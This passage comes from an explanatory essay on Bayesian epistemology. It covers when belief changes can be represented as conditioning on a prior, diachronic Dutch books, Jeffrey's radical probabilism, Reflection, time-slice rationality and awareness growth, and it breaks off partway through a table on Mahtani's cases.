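Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 exactly when an observer can do this. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, presents their theorem and extends it. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, both coherent. Q can come from P by conditioning on an added event if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every possibility w:

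Q(w) ≤ c × P(w)

The condition is necessary because, if a suitable event E exists, the probability of w is at least the probability of w and E together, which is P(E) × Q(w). So Q(w) is at most P(w) / P(E), and the constant is 1 / P(E). The condition is also sufficient because, given a constant c, the observer can construct E by giving it a probability of Q(w) / (c × P(w)) in each possibility w. In the rain example, c = 2 produces the 80% and 20% in the table, but c = 1.6 also works and produces 100% and 25%, so the change in credence doesn't determine what the added event was.

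If there are finitely many possibilities, the condition means only that no possibility's probability rises from zero. It is stricter with infinitely many. Suppose P gives successive possibilities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while Q gives them 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. The ratio of Q to P grows without limit, so conditioning on a single event of positive probability could not turn P into Q.

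If the credence in rain then falls from 80% to 30%, the observer can add a second event, with a probability of 6% given rain and 56% given no rain, whether or not E occurs. A single prior over rain and the two added events now gives 50%, 80% and 30% in turn. The same method works for any series of coherent belief states over a fixed, finite set of possibilities, even if the numbers were picked at random, as long as no possibility regains a positive probability after falling to zero.

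The restriction about zero matters for someone like Ira, who was certain that the moon is made of green cheese. If he came to doubt it, no added event could represent the change as conditionalization.

Conditioning also cannot turn a coherent belief state into an incoherent one. So no prior fits an agent whose rows for rain add up to 50% but whose credence in rain is 55%, however many events the observer adds. The same is true of an agent with 10% credence that a certain digit of pi is 7. The observer could save the prior by treating the digit as if arithmetic left it open, but would then be giving up logical omniscience. The framework in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* similarly cannot describe someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

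### Does the added event explain anything?

The observer worked out the 80% and 20% for E from the agent's new credence, so the enlarged table fits that credence automatically and could not have been used to predict it. The table also doesn't show whether the agent responded to evidence or made an error. The agent in the earlier example learns that the barometer fell and moves to 65% for rain instead of 60%. Updating on an added event with a probability of 78% in the row with rain and a falling barometer, and 63% in the row with a falling barometer and no rain, yields exactly 65%. The same event can be added whether the agent noticed something subtle about the clouds or made a mistake in its arithmetic. Huttegger grants that the added propositions may be "mere mathematical artifacts".

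The test is more demanding if the observer considers every belief state the agent *might* move to, and not only the one it did move to. The observer can represent all these possible changes as learning which one of several exclusive events is true if and only if the old distribution is a weighted average of the possible new ones. The simple device described earlier passes if it could move from 50% to either 60% or 40%, but fails if it could move only to 60% or 55%. In the failing case, adding propositions helps only if the observer supposes that the device has another possible response, such as dropping to 20%, that nobody has seen yet.

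This condition is similar to the martingale property, that present credence equals the present expectation of future credence. It is weaker because it requires only that some set of weights works, and the agent does not need to have any expectations about its future credences.

Passing the test does not show that the agent learned anything. An agent passes even if it moves from 50% confidence to 80% or 20% depending on an irrelevant coin toss. Huttegger's example is an agent that will end up in one of two belief states, and in either one will be 90% confident that it is in the other. He concludes that the existence of a suitable prior is at best necessary for rational learning.

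An added event does explain the change if there is separate evidence that the event is real. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a machine whose credences seem to its engineer to change in ways other than conditionalization. In its low-level code, however, the machine may be conditioning on propositions the engineer has no access to, and inspecting the code could confirm this. Human perception may work in a loosely similar way, but someone would have to find the relevant states in the brain before the added events could explain anything about people.

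### Ur-priors

Meacham and Michael Titelbaum discuss ur-priors, which can represent an agent's evidential standards, meaning how strongly the agent takes each possible body of evidence to support each proposition. At any time, the agent's credences should equal the ur-prior conditioned on *all* the evidence the agent has at that time.

An agent with the rain table as its ur-prior has 60% credence in rain when it knows the barometer fell. If it later forgets the reading, its evidence is the same as at the start, so its credence returns to 50%. Ordinary conditionalization cannot produce this change, because it never lowers a credence of 100%, such as the agent's credence that the barometer fell.

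Timothy Williamson proposed a theory of this type, and Sarah Moss developed it. On their view, an agent's credences should fit an underlying prior and its current knowledge, not its earlier credences. Williamson's prior is something like how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. An ur-prior that encodes one agent's standards can instead differ from person to person, which would explain why two people with the same evidence disagree.

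An observer can use an ur-prior to predict an agent's beliefs if the observer knows independently what evidence the agent has. For example, the rain table implies that if the agent has learned that it rained but has not yet seen the barometer, it will be 60% confident that the barometer fell. If the agent is 75% confident instead, either the table does not describe its standards or the agent has misapplied them.

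The predictions no longer follow if the observer can also choose the evidence. An agent might be certain on Monday that it will rain on a given day, and certain on Tuesday that it won't. An ur-prior that gives rain 50% fits both belief states if we add one event to represent Monday's evidence and another to represent Tuesday's. In general, the average of any finite list of coherent belief states over the same possibilities will serve as an ur-prior for all of them. This is even more permissive than fitting a prior to successive updates, because a possibility can now regain positive probability after falling to zero.

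The idea of an ur-prior again has some content if we consider the belief states an agent might have had. Huttegger proves that the states an agent might be in at two times can share an ur-prior only if some average of the first group equals some average of the second. Suppose that the agent's credence in rain on Friday could be anything from 60% to 70% on Monday, and anything from 20% to 40% on Tuesday. No ur-prior fits, because every average for Monday is at least 60% and every average for Tuesday is at most 40%. This agent would be sure to buy a $1 bet on rain for 50 cents on Monday and sure to sell it for the same price on Tuesday. So having an ur-prior rules out some ways of changing one's mind, but an observer can detect them only by knowing a good deal about what the agent would have believed in other circumstances.

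### When can a physical system count as Bayesian?

An observer who has only a physical system to go on must interpret it to attribute credences to it. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when such a system can consistently be interpreted as having a prior and updating it. The paper starts with a machine that has internal states, inputs and a rule for how an input changes the state. An interpretation adds a model of how some hidden fact produces the inputs, and assigns each internal state a probability distribution over that fact. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the Bayesian update of the old state's.

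One example is a counter that goes up by 1 for one input and down by 1 for the other. An observer can read it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. At a count of k, those odds are 3^k to 1.

The same counter fits the agent from the previous section that considered only coins with biases of two thirds and one third. For that agent, each head doubles the odds instead of tripling them.

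| Count | Credence in the 75% coin, first reading | Credence in the two-thirds coin, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 75% | 66.7% |
| +2 | 90% | 80% |
| +3 | 96.4% | 88.9% |

The counter's workings don't favour one column over the other. There may not even be a coin. The counter could be at a shop door, adding 1 when somebody enters and subtracting 1 when somebody leaves. Virgo and colleagues accept this. Their definition covers only the machine's internal workings, so the machine's supposed beliefs can be consistent and entirely wrong. They suggest that wider facts, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for, might favour one reading.

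Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn and its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can go from any state to any other on any input, however improbable the move, then every interpretation of it gives all its states the same beliefs. A little random noise of that kind would therefore rule out every exact interpretation in which the machine learns something. Limited memory can also make an interpretation inconsistent. If the counter sticks at +10, both interpretations in the table fail at that point, because one more head should triple the odds but does not change the state. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write similar conditions for approximate updating, which a theory of finite agents would need.

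The definition is very lenient in another respect. If a machine receives an input that its supposed beliefs ruled out, it can move to any state and still count as consistent, because Bayes' rule does not cover that case. So a machine that is certain of one hypothesis can become certain of another, which conditioning on an added event could not achieve. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) addresses the same question of what a system needs in order to have a prior, and connects these interpretations with the models that control theorists find inside regulators.

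*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes a system using only its behaviour, not its internal states. It ascribes to the system a goal and beliefs about its environment that together make the behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such description. For instance, an observer can say of any deterministic system that it believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it in fact does. This description explains nothing, and the framework does not yet include a way to rank such descriptions.

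However, such a description cannot always take the form of a belief that the agent updates. Suppose a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always exits will leave the road too early, and one who never exits will miss both, so the best policy is to choose at random whether to exit. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, no beliefs and goal ascribed to an agent in this kind of problem update from one step to the next by the framework's version of Bayes' rule. For agents without limits on memory or computation, the framework always provides beliefs that update this way.

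## Can it be reasonable to change one's mind without updating a prior?

An agent whose belief states match no prior has done something wrong only if the norm claim is true, that is, if agents ought to reason as if from one prior. The best-known defence of that claim is a Dutch book argument in which the bets are placed at different times. The argument works well against an agent that can foresee its departures from conditionalization, but much less well against one that changes its mind in ways it could not have predicted.

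### A Dutch book for conditionalization

The agent with the rain table has 60% credence in rain given that the barometer fell. Suppose that on learning of a fall it will move to 50% instead, and that a bookmaker knows this. Before anyone looks at the barometer, the bookmaker offers two bets, both fair by the agent's credences:

- **A conditional bet on rain.** The agent pays 60 cents and gets $1 if it rains. If the barometer was steady, the bookmaker cancels the bet and returns the money.
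- **A side bet on the barometer.** The agent wins 5 cents if the barometer fell and loses 5 cents if it was steady.

If the barometer fell, the agent's credence in rain drops to 50%, and the bookmaker buys the bet on rain back for 50 cents. The agent loses 5 cents in every case:

| | Conditional bet | Side bet | Sale at 50 cents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer fell, rain | +40 | +5 | −50 | −5 |
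| Barometer fell, no rain | −60 | +5 | +50 | −5 |
| Barometer steady | 0 | −5 | no sale | −5 |

Buying at 60 cents and selling at 50 costs the agent 10 cents, but only if the barometer fell. The side bet spreads this loss over both cases, so the agent loses money whether or not the barometer fell. If the agent will instead move to 65%, the bookmaker can reverse all the bets and make 2.5 cents. In general, the sure loss on a $1 bet is the credence in B multiplied by the gap between the planned credence and the conditional one.

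David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) describes a similar set of three wagers that together cost the agent 2 cents. Talbott calls the set a diachronic Dutch book because the agent cannot make the third wager at the same time as the other two.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, lists two assumptions behind the argument. The things the agent might learn must exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent must never be mistaken about what it has learned. An agent that misread a steady barometer as a falling one might sell a bet on rain for 50 cents after the bookmaker had cancelled the conditional bet, and it would then gain money if the day stayed dry.

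Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object that an agent will foresee the third bet and refuse the first two. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them. In any case, the agent's real fault may be inconsistency, as with ordinary Dutch books, since it pays 60 cents for a bet conditional on B while planning to value the same bet at 50 cents once it learns B.

### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker has to choose which side of the first two bets to take before the agent learns anything. Suppose nobody, including the agent, knows whether a falling barometer will move the agent's credence in rain to 50% or to 70%. If the bookmaker sells the conditional bet at 60 cents and the agent moves to 50%, the bookmaker profits as before. But if the agent moves to 70%, buying the bet back costs 70 cents, and the bookmaker loses 15 cents in total, including the side bet. He could keep the bet open and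 hope for a dry day, but then he is gambling on the weather.

As Abram Demski points out in *Radical Probabilism*, it is no surprise that a bookmaker who knows something the agent doesn't can take its money, so a Dutch book normally has to work without that advantage. The bookmaker in this argument has to know how the agent will respond to B, so the argument shows only that an agent that also knows this should plan to conditionalize.

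People often don't know how they will respond to new evidence. Someone might decide in advance that if a UFO landed in the yard, they would believe they were hallucinating. But they might not know what they would think of a convincing proof that P = NP, a claim most computer scientists expect to be false, until they had studied the proof.

### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

Demski breaks the standard view, Jeffrey's "dogmatic probabilism", into five assumptions:

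1. **Dynamic belief:** the agent has different belief states at different times.
2. **Static rationality:** each belief state is coherent.
3. **Empiricism:** only observations, meaning propositions the agent learns, give it reasons to change its beliefs.
4. **Dogmatism of perception:** once the agent has observed something, it is certain of it.
5. **Rigidity:** observing B doesn't change any credence conditional on B.

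Conditionalization follows from these assumptions. When the agent observes that the barometer fell, its credence in B becomes 1 by the fourth assumption, and its credence in rain given B stays at 60% by the fifth, so its credence in rain must become 60%. Empiricism also requires that beliefs change only in this way.

Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and dropped the other three. On his view, almost any change from one coherent belief state to another can be rational, although a credence can't rise from zero. His case against certainty in perception starts with someone who sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. In Demski's reconstruction, Jeffrey rejects the conditionalizer's reply that the person became certain of something and conditioned on it, because no stage of perception delivers a proposition that is certain and also explains the 80%. The person might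 not be looking at a cloth at all, and knows nothing in detail about the light reaching the eye. The retina processes signals before sending them on, and the optic nerve adds noise.

That is a good description of human sight, but the designer of a machine can choose what it treats as certain. A program could take "the camera sent this image" as certain and estimate from it what was in front of the camera. So the case against rigidity and empiricism matters more. *Radical Probabilism* calls changes that break rigidity "fluid" updates and gives everyday examples. A forecaster remembers being overconfident about similar questions and lowers a credence. A scientist grows suspicious of a theory after a run of surprises, although no known alternative predicts the data better.

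The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example. Suppose an agent thinks the odds against a hypothesis are a quadrillion to one, and then sees evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Multiplying the odds leaves the hypothesis at a million to one against. Yudkowsky would sometimes conclude instead that the original odds were a mistake. A defender of priors can reply that a careful agent would have allowed for this. If it gave one chance in a million to having badly misjudged the hypothesis, its true odds were probably never as long as a quadrillion to one. This reply works for kinds of error the agent can anticipate, but an agent that has to give a credence to every way its reasoning might go wrong needs a prior that covers many more possibilities.

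### Updating on uncertain evidence

Jeffrey is best known for a rule that drops the certainty and keeps rigidity. Suppose the agent glimpses the barometer in poor light and its credence in a fall goes from 50% to 60%. Its credence in rain should become an average of its two conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in a fall and a steady reading:

new P(A) = 0.6 × P(A given B) + 0.4 × P(A given not B) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

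In the table, the rule multiplies the credences by 0.6/0.5 in the two rows where the barometer fell and by 0.4/0.5 in the other two. Conditionalization is the special case in which the new credence in B is 1. Skyrms gave a Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule in 1987. Like the one for conditionalization, it applies to an agent that knows how it will update.

Suppose the agent also glimpses the clouds, and this puts its credence in rain at 60%. The order of the two glimpses matters. The last column of the table shows a different method, explained below.

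| | Jeffrey's rule, barometer first | Jeffrey's rule, clouds first | Likelihood ratios, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, barometer fell | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| No rain, barometer fell | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| Rain, barometer steady | 18.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| No rain, barometer steady | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| **Credence in rain** | **60.0%** | **61.5%** | **61.9%** |
| **Credence in a fall** | **61.5%** | **60.0%** | **61.9%** |

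Whichever proposition is updated last ends at exactly 60%, and the other ends above 60%. This happens because the rule specifies the credence after an update, not the strength of the evidence. Once the barometer has raised the credence in rain to 52%, a glimpse of the clouds can be much weaker evidence and still raise it to 60%. The evidence is therefore different in the two orders.

Jeffrey came to prefer a method that specifies the push evidence gives to a credence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also recommended it, and *Radical Probabilism* calls it virtual evidence. The agent needs only a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a proposition is true than if it is false. A glimpse that raises a credence from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 3 to 2. The agent multiplies the rows where the barometer fell by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales them all to sum to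 100%. It then does the same for rain, multiplying the rows where it rains by 3 and the others by 2. Both credences end at 61.9% whichever update comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

This is useful when someone else has the evidence. Demski imagines asking two experts whether an artefact is of human or alien origin. A metallurgist reports that the test results are four times as probable if the artefact is human, and an anthropologist thinks its style is twice as probable if it is alien. Together they favour a human origin by 2 to 1. Someone who started at 3 to 1 for a human origin should move to 6 to 1, or about 86%, without needing to understand either expert's reasons. The calculation assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. If both had relied on the same museum label, it would count the label twice.

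Like the added events of the previous section, virtual evidence can represent almost any coherent change. But the agent has no earlier credence in the virtual evidence, so the likelihood ratio has to come from somewhere other than its prior.

### The constraints that remain

If almost any single change is allowed, what would make a series of changes irrational? One remaining requirement is the martingale property. Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 50%, but it expects to be at either 60% or 70% by tonight, with equal probability. Its expected future credence is 65%, not 50%, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference:

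1. He buys a $1 bet on rain from the agent for 50 cents.
2. He sells the agent a ticket for 65 cents. The ticket pays 60 cents tonight if the agent's credence in rain is then 60%, and 70 cents if it is 70%.
3. Tonight he pays out on the ticket and sells the bet on rain back to the agent for the same amount, which the agent now considers a fair price.

The last two payments cancel, and the agent has lost 15 cents. The bookmaker only had to know what the agent *expected* to believe, not what it would come to believe, so this argument is more robust than the one for conditionalization. It still requires that the agent has credences about its own future credences, that it will bet according to them tonight, and that somebody can check what they are. A bounded agent that has never considered what it will think tonight has no expectation for the bookmaker to exploit.

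Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement in 1984, which he called Reflection. If the agent supposes that its future credence in rain will be 60%, its present credence on that supposition should also be 60%. Reflection implies the martingale property, but the converse is false. Suppose the agent knows that an irrelevant coin toss will move its credence from 50% to either 60% or 40%. Its expected future credence is 50%, as the martingale property requires. But supposing that its credence will be 60% gives it no information about the weather, so its present credence on that supposition is still 50%, which violates Reflection. According to *Radical Probabilism*, a version of this stronger condition holds in Skyrms's formal theory of radical probabilism, while Garrabrant and colleagues argue that it goes wrong in some cases and use a slightly weaker one.

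An agent's conditional credences should also place some constraint on its later credences. Suppose its credence in rain, given that the barometer fell, is 60%, and it is sure to find out whether the barometer fell. It should then expect its later credence in rain, if the barometer did fall, to average 60%. That credence might turn out to be 50% or 70%, but the agent shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be too high or too low. Demski warns that this rule may need further conditions.

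The other main requirement is convergence: the agent's credence in a given proposition must eventually settle down. Suppose its credence in an unproved conjecture keeps falling below 40% and rising above 60%, forever. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet from the agent at 40 cents, sell it back at 60 cents, and keep repeating this. But if the credence stops swinging while he holds the bet, he may lose his 40 cents. The proof must therefore assume either that he knows the swings will continue or that a Dutch book may risk a limited amount for unlimited winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues take the second option, and Demski mentions that other versions of radical probabilism have other proofs.

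Conditionalization does not guarantee convergence, as the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin showed. Adding more hypotheses helps only until something else happens that the prior leaves out. Suppose an agent allows for every possible bias but assumes that the tosses are independent. The coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The share of heads at the end of each run alternates between about 17% and about 83%, so the agent's credence that the coin favours heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The agent's defender can add a hypothesis about runs, but a critic can then find another sequence for which the new prior also fails. Demski isn't sure whether the defender or the critic would win if this continued.

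Convergence is therefore stricter than conditionalization in one way, but it places no limit on any finite stretch of changes. An agent that lives for 80 years can have wildly swinging beliefs the whole time without violating it. Calibration, a related requirement on an agent's track record, also places no limit on finite stretches. If things happen 90% of the time when the agent says 80%, a bookmaker who bets on them at 85% will profit in the long run but may lose along the way. In practice, the martingale property is the main constraint on how an agent's beliefs change.

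### Where do the updates come from?

Jeffrey's theory describes how credences may change but not what changes them. A critic can object that the theory gives no guidance without a formula for updating, and that with one the agent can predict its updates, so the Dutch book argument requires them to be rigid after all.

*Radical Probabilism* answers that an agent can follow a definite rule without being able to predict the result, because it hasn't finished the calculation. An agent with 10% credence that a distant digit of pi is 7 may know exactly which program it will run to find out, but not whether its credence will go to 0 or 1. It can satisfy the martingale property by giving 10% credence to ending up at 1. An agent might also run a quick test suggesting that a large number is very probably prime, raise its credence to 95%, and then have to adjust its other beliefs. Demski adds that the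 standard view doesn't explain where updates come from either, since it takes the observations as given.

The answer deals with the dilemma, but it makes unpredictability depend on who is predicting. A bookmaker with a faster computer could run the agent's program first and know the update in advance, so a theory of this kind needs a limit on how much computing a bookmaker may do. Ordinary Dutch books raise a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that exploiting incoherent credences might require knowing a very complicated logical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues limit their bookmakers to strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task.

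It is also hard to defend Jeffrey by appealing to calculation, because his agents are coherent at every moment, so they are already certain of every digit of pi and have nothing to calculate. Demski acknowledges that logical induction need not satisfy the second assumption, static rationality, and says he can't imagine being very interested in radical probabilism without uncertainty about logic. The most convincing examples of fluid updates therefore involve agents with semi-coherent belief states, which Jeffrey's own theory doesn't cover.

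### Drugs and forgetting

Reflection seems to give terrible advice to an agent that expects its judgement to fail. Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample, including these:

- **Irrationality.** You are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection tells you to be 99% confident now.
- **Forgetting.** You are eating spaghetti. Later you will remember only that you eat spaghetti at 10% of your dinners, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 10%. Reflection tells you to lower it to 10% while the plate is in front of you.
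- **Persuasion.** You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. Reflection tells you to treat his future report of heads as proof.

Briggs replies that Reflection holds only if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and that what it learns will be true. For an agent that meets these conditions and knows its own credences, Reflection follows from being coherent now. An agent that expects to fall short should correct for the expected error. When Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so the right credence is 95%, five percentage points below your future credence of 100%.

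Briggs argues that the Dutch book against people who violate Reflection exposes self-doubt, not incoherence. The agent suspects that it will fail to conditionalize, and if someone is about to drug it, the suspicion is correct. Ordinary mistakes needn't lead an agent to violate Reflection. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but thinks he is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. His expected errors cancel, so he obeys Reflection, and a finite agent could often do the same.

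Demski replies that a radical probabilist trusts what it would conclude by continuing to reason well, not whatever it happens to believe next. A mind-altering pill interrupts that reasoning, so the agent doesn't trust the beliefs the pill would give it. This is the right answer, but the agent can reach it only because it can already tell good reasoning from an interruption. Demski concedes that we have no exact specification of our own thinking and may not know what would count as continuing it properly.

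For Briggs, good reasoning is conditionalization or, in an appendix, Jeffrey's rule. A radical probabilist can't use this account, because both rules are rigid, meaning that they hold certain conditional credences fixed. By Briggs's standard, an agent that expects to make fluid updates, which change those credences, expects to be incoherent over time. Whether such an agent should trust its future self therefore depends on whether rethinking a conditional credence can improve it. Rethinking surely can help an agent that cannot finish its calculations in advance.

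### Hidden evidence

Perhaps fluid updates only look like departures from conditionalization. Demski imagines a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on everything he perceives. You hear only some of his opinions and a few of his reasons, for example that he decided against getting a cat after seeing a hairball in a neighbour's apartment. His credences seem to you to drift for no reason because you can't see the evidence that changes them. Our own credences might seem to us to drift in the same way, because we aren't aware of all the evidence we update on.

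*Radical Probabilism* replies that nothing obliges us to assume hidden evidence, and that hidden evidence doesn't guarantee convergence or calibration, both of which Demski's version of radical probabilism requires. The first point is fair but doesn't show that the hidden-evidence account is false. For changes in opinion about the weather or cats, both accounts may fit everything we can observe. But hidden evidence can't explain what an agent learns by calculating, because a coherent agent would already have known it.

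### Does the past matter at all?

Some philosophers think that radical probabilism still ties a person's present credences too closely to their past ones. David Christensen argues that one person's credences at different times don't need to fit together any more than two people's credences do. Suppose Ann is 60% confident of rain and Bob is 50% confident. A bookmaker can sell Ann a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, buy the same bet from Bob for 50 cents, and make 10 cents whether or not it rains. This doesn't show that Ann or Bob is irrational. On Christensen's view, the same pair of bets doesn't show that Ann is irrational if she was 60% confident on Monday and is 50% confident on Tuesday.

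Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have developed this thought into time-slice rationality. On this view, what an agent ought to believe now depends only on its present state, including its evidence and any memories, so its past credences don't in themselves constrain it. Someone who can't remember yesterday's credence therefore isn't at fault for failing to match it. The view can also explain when to trust a future self. An agent should defer to its future self, as it would to another person, if it expects that self to be better informed and to reason well. It shouldn't defer to the drugged self, because it doesn't expect that self to reason well.

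The usual objection is that the view allows arbitrary swings. If both 40% and 60% are reasonable credences in rain on the same evidence, an agent could switch between them every hour, with no new evidence or further thought, and be perfectly rational at each moment. Briggs replies to Christensen along these lines, arguing that because inference and planning take time, an agent's earlier and later selves need to agree more than two strangers do. The requirement must let agents change their minds but rule out changes that make no sense from their current point of view. Briggs thinks conditionalization is the right requirement, though the martingale property is a more lenient candidate.

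Hedden can rule out swings between 40% and 60% by denying that both credences are reasonable. If each body of evidence supports exactly one credence, an agent with unchanged evidence has no reason to change its credence. Something must then determine what each body of evidence supports, and in Hedden's account it is one rational ur-prior shared by everyone. The agent's past credences no longer matter, but the norm claim becomes more demanding, since the agent must match an ideal prior it may never have held and probably couldn't compute.

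## What happens when an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered?

An ideal ur-prior of Hedden's kind would have to cover hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. Real agents have credences only in propositions they can entertain, and they sometimes come to entertain new ones, which philosophers call awareness growth. Awareness growth is harder to reconcile with a prior than an ordinary change of mind, because the agent has no earlier credence in the new proposition to update.

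### Unawareness and low probability

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, imagines someone who has never heard of short stories. This person receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Suppose their credences are 2/3 for a novel and 1/3 for poems.

Having no credence in short stories is different from giving them a credence of zero. As Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would bet everything she owns on that. Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, so she has no opinion about either that she could bet on.

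Conditionalization can raise a low credence. If Carol gave short stories one chance in a thousand, strong enough evidence could make her nearly certain of them. But if she has never thought of them, she is in the same position as Alice in the game of Chicken. Her table has no row for the new possibility, and conditionalization, Jeffrey's rule and likelihood ratios can't add one. Giving the possibility a credence of zero wouldn't help, since no update could raise it.

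Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways the table can grow. In refinement, existing rows split, as when it occurs to Carol that the book might be a paperback or a hardback. In expansion, a new row appears beside the old ones, as with short stories. Carol doesn't have to learn that anything is true in either case. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, give the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and learns nothing more. He may still change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true.

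### A reserve for "something else"

Carol could have prepared for surprises by keeping some credence for "something else". Philosophers call such a proposition a catch-all. The idea goes back to a 1970 paper by Abner Shimony. Suppose she had started with 1/2 for a novel, 1/4 for poems and 1/4 for the catch-all. On hearing of short stories, she could divide the catch-all's 1/4 between short stories and whatever she still hasn't thought of.

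The trouble is that "something else" makes no definite predictions. Suppose Carol notices that the parcel is thin. She thinks that 10% of novels and 40% of poetry collections would make such a thin parcel, but what percentage should she use for books of a kind she has never thought of? Her new credences depend heavily on the answer:

| Chance of a thin parcel given "something else" | Novel | Poems | Something else |
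|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Poems are twice as probable as a novel in every row, so the catch-all does not affect the comparison between the hypotheses Carol can describe. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite credence, or none. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought nobody could estimate the catch-all's probability reliably.

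De Canson replies that people often know something useful about a catch-all. If Carol's friend loves experimental literature, the book is probably something more unusual than a novel or a collection of poems. A physicist who has seen many theories fail may reasonably expect the true one to be something nobody has proposed. Ordinary hypotheses can also be as obscure as a catch-all. Someone without training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". Anyone with a credence in rain also has one in its negation, which covers everything else the weather might do.

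This answers the objection that a catch-all can't have a sensible credence. Steele and Stefánsson raise a different worry, that "everything I haven't thought of" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which the agent has no access to. They accept that people can entertain catch-alls but doubt that rationality requires it.

On de Canson's view, awareness growth is always refinement. Carol used to lump short stories together with every other unfamiliar kind of book, and now she can tell them apart. The space of possibilities never changes, so she could in principle keep one prior her whole life. But that prior doesn't determine how much of the 25% she reserved for "something else" belongs to short stories, because she had no credence in short stories given "something else". It also limits short stories to 25% at first. If she remembers that her friend has just published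 a book of pieces too short to be novels, she may want to give short stories 60%, and then she has to depart from the prior.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that needs no reserve. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, keep the ratios among the old possibilities and take credence for the new one from all of them in proportion. If Carol gives short stories 1/4, her other credences shrink by a quarter:

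| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Poems | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Short stories | no credence | 1/4 |

After Carol thinks of short stories, she still considers a novel twice as probable as poems. Keeping this ratio fixed is called reverse Bayesianism because the change is conditionalization run backwards. If Carol later learned that the book was not short stories, she would drop that possibility, rescale the other credences and return to 2/3 for a novel and 1/3 for poems. A refinement, which divides existing possibilities more finely, leaves the old credences unchanged. For example, when she thinks of paperbacks and hardbacks, she splits her credence in a novel between the two formats, and the parts add up to 2/3.

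Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One is that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which other options she is aware of. According to Schipper, an experiment he ran with Ma in 2017 did not reject this assumption. However, the participants only became aware of extra lottery prizes, not of ideas that might change how they saw the world.

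The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get, since giving short stories either 1% or 90% would preserve the ratio. Later versions let more change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some old possibilities, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a step of ordinary conditioning.

### When the new possibility changes the comparison

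Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become 80% confident that they are having an affair and 20% confident that they are just good friends. Someone then suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which makes the visit much less suspicious. You might reasonably move to 40% for an affair and 60% for friendship, which changes the ratio from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3. Steele and Stefánsson use this story, without the numbers, to argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality.

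They give a similar example for refinement. You wonder whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents a pair of cases that is harder to answer. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give each of them 50%, and then realise that there might be another tenant. In the second, a fair coin is about to land. You think the tails side always shows a lion, and then realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Suppose the new possibility gets 20% in each case. These seem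 to be the natural responses:

| Flat | Coin | Before, in both | Flat, after | Coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | 50% | 40% | 50% |
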